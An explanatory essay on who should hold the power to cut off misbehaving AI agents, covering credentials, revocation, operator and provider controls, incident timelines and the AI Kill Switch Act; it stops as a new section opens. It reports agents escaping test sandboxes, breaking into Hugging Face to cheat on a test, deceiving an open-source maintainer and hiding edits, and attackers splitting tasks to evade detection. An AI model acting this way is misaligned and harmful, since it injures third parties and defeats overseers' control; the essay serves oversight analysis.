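# Who should have the power to cut off a misbehaving AI agent from the internet

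## How an AI agent acts online and where it can be cut off

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions on other systems to reach a goal. It can log in to an airline's site, pick a seat and pay, rather than just describe flights as a chatbot would. Companies now run agents that shop, answer customers and write code, and much of that work happens on other people's computers. Some agents have done serious harm there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

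Several parties are involved when an AI agent acts online, and each can stop part of what it does. The model provider is the company that runs the AI model the agent uses. The operator is the company or person that starts and controls the agent, and is sometimes also the model provider. The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The receiving service is the website, bank or other system on which the agent tries to act. There is no single "kill switch", though people often talk as if there were. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, counts at least six places where someone can interrupt a running agent and finds that no single party can stop the agent entirely.

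### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find running shoes for under $120 and buy them. The agent's authority starts with that request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that such requests express a goal but leave out limits that a computer could check, such as which shops the agent may use and until when. Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to supply these limits with signed records. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes two: an "intent mandate", which records the user's instruction, and a "cart mandate", which approves the particular purchase. The agent may generate the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the terms of the intent mandate exactly. The user can end the agent's authority to buy the shoes by withdrawing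 the instruction, provided everyone who relies on it learns of the withdrawal. This has no effect on the agent's work for other people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for the model and its surrounding program, set up for one user with that user's history, tools and memory. The operator starts each instance and can end one while leaving thousands of others running, or end them all. But ending an instance does not stop a sub-agent it has already started, for example to compare prices, or a job it has scheduled on another company's server. Even the instance's own actions may be hard to stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents and found that none reliably kept a run's actions from taking effect after it was paused, cancelled or timed out. If the operator will not act,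 the cloud company that rents it servers can shut them down, though the operator may start the program again elsewhere.

The program calls the model to decide its next move. The model returns text, which does nothing until the program executes it, a point Perez emphasizes. If the model provider stops answering, the program gets no new decisions, but it keeps running and can still carry out instructions it already has. The provider can close one operator's account, which affects only that operator's agents, or withdraw the model from everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers because it could not single out the foreign nationals whom a US government order covered. An operator with a second supplier, or with a downloadable model on its own machines, may lose very little either way. Below the model there are only the processors and the electricity. Cutting the power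 is crude because it halts everything running on that equipment, and it can also corrupt the logs that investigators will want.

At the shop, the agent presents a credential, which is a digital proof (a key, token or certificate) that gives it access. Visa, for example, vets shopping agents and gives each approved agent its own signing key, VentureBeat reported in *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its request, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's public key, as Visa explains to developers. This makes the card network another gatekeeper, because an agent that lost Visa's approval would have trouble proving itself to shops that ask for it, though the loss would make no difference at shops that don't.

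How easily a credential can be withdrawn depends on its type. The simplest is a static key, which works for whoever holds it, and Surapani and colleagues describe its revocation as manual and irregular. Other credentials are designed to expire quickly. Revocation is harder for tokens that let the holder make a narrower copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. If the user withdraws the first token, there is no clear and immediate way to pass the withdrawal down the chain, a problem South calls largely unsolved. His paper suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, which would limit the damage if revocation comes late. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by sub-agents. The contract would settle who is in the right, but it would stop a sub-agent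 only at services that check whether its credential is still valid, and notifying those services of a revocation is a separate technical problem.

Some agents present no credential of their own. An agent that uses a web browser, clicking and typing as a person would, looks like the user to an online shop. The shop could lock the user's account, but it has no agent credential to reject. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, would let such agents attach a signature to their web requests.

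The shop can also refuse to sell to the agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents use a shop's checkout, allows the shop to accept or decline purchases by agent or by transaction. Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels", entrances for agents only, which a service could close during an emergency while people kept using the ordinary site. A shop can take either measure quickly and without anyone else's consent, but the agent can still try other shops. A shop without a separate channel must also first work out which visitors are agents, and the usual puzzles for checking that a visitor is human tend to be unreliable.

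An agent's purchase can be stopped before the payment goes through. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, a guide for sellers, describes a token that stands in for the user's card without revealing its number. The operator limits the token to one seller, a maximum amount and an expiry date, and can revoke it at any time. The seller cannot create a payment with a revoked token. The bank that issued the card can also decline the charge. A payment that has already gone through stands until someone refunds it.

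A cut-off can fail even when everyone believes it has worked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that applies to the shoe purchase. The agent reserves a pair and places an order in a queue, and then the user changes her mind. The operator gets confirmation that the task has been cancelled, revokes the token and sees the program exit. All three steps succeed, but the order still goes through because the queue had already accepted it. In Zhu and Wang's tests, runs that only cancelled the task, or only withdrew authority at its source, let a scheduled action through. Runs that also put up a barrier at the receiving end blocked it. The test suite is small and their own, and the method needs the receiving services to take part. If a service cannot give evidence that it has closed the path, the method returns "indeterminate" instead of assuming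 success, which seems right.

### Five kinds of cut-off

Writers on the subject use "shut down", "revoke" and "block" loosely, and the differences matter once people start arguing over who may do which.

| Measure | Who can take it | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation: permanent withdrawal of a credential or registration before it expires | Whoever issued it, often at the operator's request | Use of that credential at services that check | Other credentials, and orders already accepted |
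| Suspension: temporary withdrawal, which the issuer can lift without creating a new identity | Whoever issued it | The same, for a time | The same |
| Blocking: refusal to deal with the agent | The receiving service | Access to that service | The agent's work everywhere else |
| Model shutdown: withdrawal of the model itself | The model provider | New output for every agent that uses the model | Programs with instructions in hand, and agents on other models |
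| Removal of identity: deletion of the agent's registration and permissions | The operator, or the body that keeps the register | The agent's standing with every service that honours the removal | Copies under another identity, or under none |

Surapani and colleagues fit these into a life cycle of four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. Registration gives the shopping agent an entry with an identifier, an owner and a list of permitted tools. Once active, it can use its credentials. Suspension removes that ability but keeps the entry, so the agent can return under the same identity. Retirement is final, but the record is kept in case someone later needs to establish who authorised what. Most changes of state would be routine. The first reason they list for revocation is that the task is finished, followed by changes of model, leaked keys and abnormal patterns of calls. Tang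 and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, want permission to depend continuously on how the agent behaves, which would make suspension common.

South distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing its identity. An agent that has lost only its current credentials may keep its registration and the trust that other systems place in it, and so remain a dormant threat. He recommends deleting the identity and removing it from every access list. This still allows keeping a record of a retired agent's history, as long as its permissions are removed.

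The term "the agent" is often ambiguous, although the discussion so far assumes it refers to one thing. It could mean the instance buying the shoes, every instance of the same product, or everything the operator runs. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance a unique identifier (ID) that can carry further information, such as certificates about the agent's properties and a link to a legally responsible person. The link need not be public; an intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when the law requires. An ID could connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it and let several services recognise the same misbehaving agent. Existing tools do this badly because a login token usually works at only one service and many machines may share an internet address.

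Two weaknesses in the proposal directly affect cut-offs. An ID helps only if services recognise it, so the first agents to carry one gain little. The proposal also depends on issuers to grant certificates honestly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite research that found sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

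A cutoff also needs to be precise to protect people who have done nothing wrong. Zhu and Wang consider a sub-agent that works for two clients at once. If one client's authority ends and the operator deletes the sub-agent, the other client loses legitimate work. If the operator leaves the sub-agent running without further precautions, it may keep using the authority that has ended.

### Certificates, domain names and botnets

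The internet already has ways to withdraw trust from websites and break up hostile networks, and much of the evidence about cutting off agents comes from their use.

A web certificate is a small file that a website uses to prove its identity to a browser. It ties the site's name to a cryptographic key, and a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name. The authority can revoke the certificate, at the owner's request or on its own initiative. Browser makers have more power, because they choose which authorities their browsers trust, and an authority they drop can no longer vouch for any site to those browsers' users. Neither step shuts down the website's server, but visitors whose browsers detect a revocation see a warning. An agent's signing key works in much the same way, but the grounds for revocation differ. An ordinary certificate shows only that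 its holder controls a name, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid one, whereas people who want to revoke agents' credentials mostly want to do it for bad conduct.

A domain name is the readable address of a website, such as example.com, which the domain name system translates into the numerical address of a server. The owner registers the name through a company called a registrar. A registry is a directory that lists names or agents and vouches for some facts about them. Each domain ending, such as .com, has a registry that keeps the master list of its names. Both the registrar and the registry can suspend a name, under their own rules or a court's order, and almost no one can then use it to reach the site. The server keeps running, though, and its owner can register another name. A registry of agents would keep a similar list and could suspend an agent's listing. This might have less effect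 than suspending a domain name, because visitors use a website's name to find it, while an agent contacts shops itself and they may never look it up.

A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Only the attacker has an off switch. Police and technology companies seize the servers or domain names the attacker uses to send commands, generally with a court's permission. Internet providers can disconnect infected machines, and owners can clean them. Seizing the command servers leaves the infections in place, so an attacker who finds another way to reach the machines can start again. A botnet resembles an agent whose copies have spread across several companies' computers, particularly if the operator is hiding or refuses to help. It is a poor model for the shopping agent, which has a lawful operator whom the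 shop can contact and a user who still wants the purchase made.

### Whose decision binds whom

Operators can already stop their own agents, though imperfectly, and hardly anyone objects to that. The dispute is over who else may stop an agent and who has to follow that decision. A shop's decision to block an agent applies only to that shop, while a registry's decision to suspend a domain name takes effect across almost all of the internet.

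The authority to cut off an agent could be central, federated or decentralised. Under a central authority, one body's decision binds everyone. Under a federated authority, several bodies follow common rules, each can cut agents off within its own domain, and they can expel one another. Under a decentralised authority, each receiving service or user decides for itself, and no decision binds the rest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, similarly classifies the settings in which companies deploy agents. In some, one organisation governs every agent; in others, several organisations share a set of rules and none can act alone on the whole; on the open internet, there is no central governing authority. These are settings in which a company finds itself, whereas the three kinds of authority are arrangements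 that people could choose. The open internet already has roughly decentralised control, so anyone who wants central or federated control over agents there has to build it.

Four candidates to hold the cutoff power have serious support: the agent's operator, a government, a federation of registries, and each website or user. They can be compared on four tests: speed, error and abuse, borders, and fair process. Speed is measured by exposure time, the time from an agent's first harmful act until no service accepts it any longer. The second test covers how often a power is used against the wrong agent and how easily its holder can turn it against a competitor or a critic. Borders matter because the user, the operator, the servers and the shop may be in four different countries. Fair process means notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. The tests conflict, most sharply between speed and fair process,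 because a power fast enough to stop an agent in mid-purchase leaves almost no time to hear from its operator first.

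## The case for leaving the decision to the agent's operator

An operator can usually stop its own agent faster than anyone else can, because it started the program and needs no one's permission to end it. Ending the program stops the agent at every shop, bank and website it was using, in any country, except for sub-agents and orders already in a queue. A shop that blocks the same agent protects only itself, and a government that wants the agent stopped may first have to persuade another government.

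The operator also knows more about the agent than outsiders do. Suppose a bank sees an agent log in at three in the morning and move a customer's savings to a new account. The bank can check that the agent's credential is valid, but a valid credential is weak evidence that the customer asked for the transfer. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes knowing who an agent is from knowing what somebody authorised it to do. The operator has the customer's instruction and a log of what the agent did, so it is less likely than the bank to cut off an agent that was doing its job. Bhushan also warns that the record of who authorised what can get lost as a request passes between programs. The operator therefore has this advantage only if it keeps good records.

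An operator that stops a useful agent loses business and may break its contract with the user. If it leaves a harmful agent running, it may have to compensate the people harmed. It therefore has a reason to avoid both mistakes, whereas an official who orders a cut-off would usually bear neither cost. Letting the operator decide also raises few questions of fair process, because nobody needs a hearing before switching off their own software, though a user who was relying on the agent might have a complaint.

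### What the operator can do and what the provider can do

The operator and the model provider are often different companies. A travel firm, for example, might run a booking agent on a model it rents from Anthropic or OpenAI. The firm can end the agent's sessions, withdraw its keys, and remove its identity from the company directory, which the firm's systems check before letting anyone in. The firm cannot change the model or stop others from using it.

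The provider can ban the firm's account or withdraw the model altogether, but it has no access to the firm's directory and cannot cancel a key that an airline issued to the firm. The provider sees whatever the agent's program sends to the model, which is usually a lot, but it has to infer the purpose from that.

People who want to leave the decision with the operator usually count on the provider as a back-up. If the travel firm is careless, or turns out to be a front for criminals, the provider can cut it off under the terms of use that the firm has already accepted. This requires no new law or institution.

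### An operator that was the attacker

The back-up has worked at least once, in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on their own, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

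Anthropic spent the ten days after it detected the campaign working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. It made the case public in November. The operator was the attacker and had no intention of stopping its own agents. Anthropic stopped them under its own rules, even though the people behind them were working for a foreign state. A court would have struggled to do that in ten days.

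Still, the provider, Anthropic, had trouble recognising the attack even though it had the requests on its own systems. The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic detected the attack only because it was sustained. Anthropic gives no date for the first intrusion, so outsiders cannot work out how long the targets were exposed.

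The bans also had a limited effect. They ended the group's use of Claude, but Anthropic found signs that the attackers had already given other teams lasting access to some victims' systems. Only the victims could remove that access, so the notifications probably mattered as much as the bans. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the group had moved to another company's model the next day, Anthropic would not have known.

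### Kill switches for sale

Operators can now buy products advertised as able to stop an agent at the press of a button. Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, advertises a "kill switch" that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens across a business. Okta's instructions to customers describe a slower process, in which an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, but for now it tells customers who want a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a manual procedure ready.

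CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 for customers' internal agents on systems that use its Falcon software. According to Subin's CNBC report, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (2026), the product can detect what agents are doing, but a person must decide to cut one off or let it back. The switch leaves the agent's code in place and cuts its access to AI models at the gateway through which the company routes requests to those models.

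The product currently does less than its name suggests. *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is still developing controls for individual computers, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. An agent that reaches a model without going through the gateway would presumably keep running.

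These products should shorten the time between deciding to stop an agent and stopping it. They do much less to shorten the time it takes the company to realise that something is wrong, which made up most of the delay in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in an environment it meant to keep closed off from the internet, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents broke in to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

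OpenAI was the operator, the model provider and the user, so no customer was involved. It had written the task and had the logs. If operators can be relied on to stop their own agents, this should have been an easy case.

The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face later published a more detailed reconstruction, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents for that reconstruction, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which also sums the daily totals to 17,613.

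| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test; on-call responders advise that they need not stop it | |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take the affected service offline and revoke the agents' credentials | |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and within a day agents are on the internet again | |
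| 11–13 July | No one notices the attack | Agents break into production systems; Hugging Face detects them and cuts off access on the 13th |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert comes at 12:03 UTC; staff begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 | |
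| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about credentials it has found | Hugging Face replies that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the model family behind most of the attack | |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack and cut the agents off, with an alert system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise. It then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own part only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

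Hugging Face wasn't especially quick either. The agents first extracted secrets from its systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, about 58 hours before the last agent action that Hugging Face recovered. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. That response may not be the only reason the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the incident, found that roughly 700 agents took part and that many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the reviewers could not establish.

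OpenAI's record before the attack is harder to excuse. Its staff had seen the agents misbehave three times by 5 July. In June the responders traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. In July they revoked the agents' credentials, which many proposals for governing agents treat as the remedy. The agents were back on the internet three days later because the same models were still working on the same tasks. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

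The 19 July alert was about OpenAI's own network, which the agents had started attacking again. OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face itself. Although OpenAI had a security team on duty and all the powers it needed over the agents, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stop. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud services.

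One argument for the operator is that it can stop the agent itself. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, it ended just the attack on Hugging Face. Only OpenAI could stop the test runs and restrict access to the model, and it did both once it understood what was happening. Even then, OpenAI's teams reported all work with the model family shut down by 23 July, but later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

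For a week, one company knew about the harm but not who was behind it, and OpenAI, which controlled the agents, did not know about the harm. The two companies were in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. On 20 July they compared the credentials, an account the agents had used and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and made the connection the same day. A public announcement had not been enough to reveal the link. The companies had to exchange technical details, and nothing had obliged or prompted them to do so earlier.

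In the same incident, a provider's controls also hindered the victim. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says it doesn't see this as an argument against safety measures on hosted models, which is fair, but the episode does count against the idea that a provider always has the context to decide well.

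### A faster stop at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident two weeks later as the operator of models built by outside companies. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

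In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Once AISI noticed, it acted quickly. On 28 July its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. This is about as good a response as one could hope for from an operator, and much better than that of OpenAI, which took five and a half hours just to begin stopping its runs.

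But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, so the exposure time was up to three days, and the quick stop took only an hour of that. AISI caught the problem through general security monitoring and had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran. Someone on the open-source project must also have publicly challenged the agent's code before AISI stopped it, because the agent responded by editing its earlier posts to look harmless. As at Hugging Face, people affected by the agent objected while its operator was still unaware of the problem.

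As a trusted tester, AISI had the providers' filters switched off, so they could not help. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access. Bhushan distinguishes the two incidents because OpenAI's agents defeated the controls around them, whereas AISI's agents used access they already had for things nobody had authorised. An operator that watches only for escapes would miss the second kind of incident.

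The operator's knowledge of the task helped less than the theory suggests. In several runs, AISI's faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. Stopping the runs also did not remove what the agents had left on GitHub, which hosts the project. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left there, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them.

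The incident shows that a capable and well-meaning operator can take three days to notice misbehavior. The 10 runs in 122 are not a good estimate of how often agents in general misbehave, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent and the test conditions were unusually permissive.

### Better monitoring

OpenAI's answer to the blind spot is to watch its agents more closely. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and a second AI system can scan that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI already did this for much of its other work, but not for the July tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing, but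 OpenAI was judging its own later system with hindsight.

An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the responders on 27 June had an alert but decided against a stop. The more important change may therefore be a new rule for severe alerts, under which someone now has to justify continuing the activity rather than stopping it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. If the alert is severe and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

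If OpenAI's plan works, the agents would have about an hour before they are stopped. In July they needed just under 13 hours to get from their first foothold on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines, so a one-hour limit would have made a large difference. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. These measures will cause some false alarms. That seems tolerable when OpenAI is mostly interrupting its own research, but a provider that applied the same rule to its customers would be interrupting other people's businesses after only half an hour of suspicion.

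Ordinary operators probably can't do any of this. OpenAI and AISI employ specialists in this problem, but a travel firm with one booking agent doesn't. If the firm rents its model, it may not even be able to read the model's full reasoning. The provider could monitor the agent for the firm, but then the provider would be making the decision, and it knows less about what the firm's customers want.

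However, the travel firm's agent is much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into other systems during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. The July incident shows how an operator can fail when the agents are unusually dangerous, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary agents will need stopping.

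### Who checks the operator

The other common objection is that operators have a motive to leave a misbehaving agent running. They earn money or learn something from a running agent, and admitting that it has done harm can be expensive. The incidents do not prove that this affected anyone's judgement. OpenAI has not explained why its responders let the test continue in June, and they may simply have misread the danger. OpenAI also went public the day after it made the connection with Hugging Face, and it says it has since put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

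Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for most of the information about the incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it with Redwood Research, another research group. Their reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and read unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR stands by its findings, but says that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

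The review's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and its plans to fix the problem, and the dates it covered excluded the response of 19 July. The review therefore contains a lot of detail about the agents' behavior but little about why the operator took so long to stop them, which is the question that matters for deciding who should hold the power to cut an agent off.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now wants companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. This would make it harder for an operator to hide a failure, but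 the investigations would still come after the harm.

A duty to report could help sooner, depending on what companies must report and to whom. If it covered only serious incidents the operator already knew about, OpenAI would have had nothing to report about Hugging Face until 20 July. It would have been more useful if someone had reported the May and June warnings, or if Hugging Face had had somewhere to send the technical traces it found so that operators could check them against their own systems. The second idea would make the operator's power depend partly on information from the services its agents attack, which seems right given that Hugging Face noticed first.

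Economists tend to favor liability as the reply. If operators have to pay for the damage their agents do, they will spend money on noticing it. Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got loose. The comparison is of limited help because the Act mostly punishes intentional access without permission. Robert Morris released a program meant to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside its own, so a prosecutor would struggle to show intent. A civil claim for carelessness looks more promising and fits the June decision better.

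Contracts are a weaker safeguard than supporters of operator control assume. They protect users, who have agreed terms with the operator, but the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no agreement with AISI. Any claim also requires the victim to know whom to sue, and on 16 July Hugging Face had thousands of logged actions but did not know who was responsible for them. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs that link to a legally responsible person. These would help with agents that carry them, but an agent that has escaped from a test is unlikely to have one.

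These are good reasons to give the operator the first duty to stop an agent, with the provider behind it, but they do not justify making everyone else wait. If Hugging Face had needed OpenAI's agreement before shutting the agents out, the attack could have gone on for another week. Some operators will not want to stop their agents, like the group that Anthropic banned, and some of them will use downloadable models, which leave no provider to ban them. OpenAI expects downloadable models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI companies to build in a way to shut their models down, but a company could still decide that a shutdown was unnecessary, as OpenAI's responders did in June.

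## The case for a government power to order agents stopped

Only a government can make a company stop an agent that the company wants to keep running. A customer can cancel its contract and a bank can block the agent's login, but if the operator and the model provider both think the agent is harmless, it will keep running wherever it still has access. Supporters of a government power need not believe that AI companies are reckless, only that a company will sometimes be wrong about its own product, as OpenAI was in June 2026 when its responders let the test continue.

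The company also leaves some people out of its calculation. Suppose the travel firm's booking agent sends an airline so many requests that the airline's site becomes too slow for passengers to check in. The firm will think about its own customers and about whether the airline might sue. It has little reason to think about the passengers, because none of them has a contract with the firm and each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A public body has a duty to consider those passengers, as well as the people a cut-off would harm, such as the patients of a hospital that books appointments with the same model.

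A government can also act on several companies at once. Anthropic could ban the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign only from its own models, but a government agency could send a description of the attackers to every large provider and require each to look for them. The agency might also have information from intelligence services that no provider has.

Government officials would also be easier to hold accountable for a bad decision. Nobody outside OpenAI could overrule its responders in June. If an official makes a similar mistake, the people affected can go to court, legislators can demand an explanation and voters can eventually remove the government. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations made a related argument in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They want the government to set safety standards because, under voluntary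 transparency, companies decide how much to disclose.

Governments already do something like this with other products. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026), the Democratic congressman behind the main US bill, points to the agencies that order contaminated food off the shelves and make car companies recall dangerous cars. The comparison is good, but it supports a power with more procedural safeguards than Lieu's bill contains. Under US food-safety law, the Food and Drug Administration must normally give a company the chance to recall food voluntarily before ordering a recall, and must offer a hearing within two days of the order.

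### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers only large companies with expensive systems. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or something that incorporates it, and offer it to others. Together with its affiliates, it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days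 of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

The bill would therefore not cover the travel firm, though it would probably cover the provider of the firm's model. This makes the bill mainly a power over models, but one provision comes close to a power to cut off a single agent. Companies would have to be able to suspend access for a particular account, user or "use pattern" that either the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk. They would also have to be able to end all users' access, stop the model from producing output, and shut the system down.

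The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
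- The system escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and getting hold of its own model weights, the numbers that make up the model.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A company that learned of a covered incident would have 15 days to report it.

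Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would send Congress a report.

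Lieu describes the response as graduated, with a shutdown only as a last resort, but the section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first. Elsewhere, the text lists graduated steps, from slowing a model down or disabling one capability, through suspension, to shutdown, with the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary only has to consider requiring companies to be capable of these steps.

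A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. These penalties would deter large companies less than small ones. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so $20 million a day would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a judge.

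The company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours of the order to reconsider it, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it filed within 60 days.

The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

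### The order of 12 June 2026

Before Lieu introduced his bill, the US government had used a law written for another purpose to force a company to withdraw two models.

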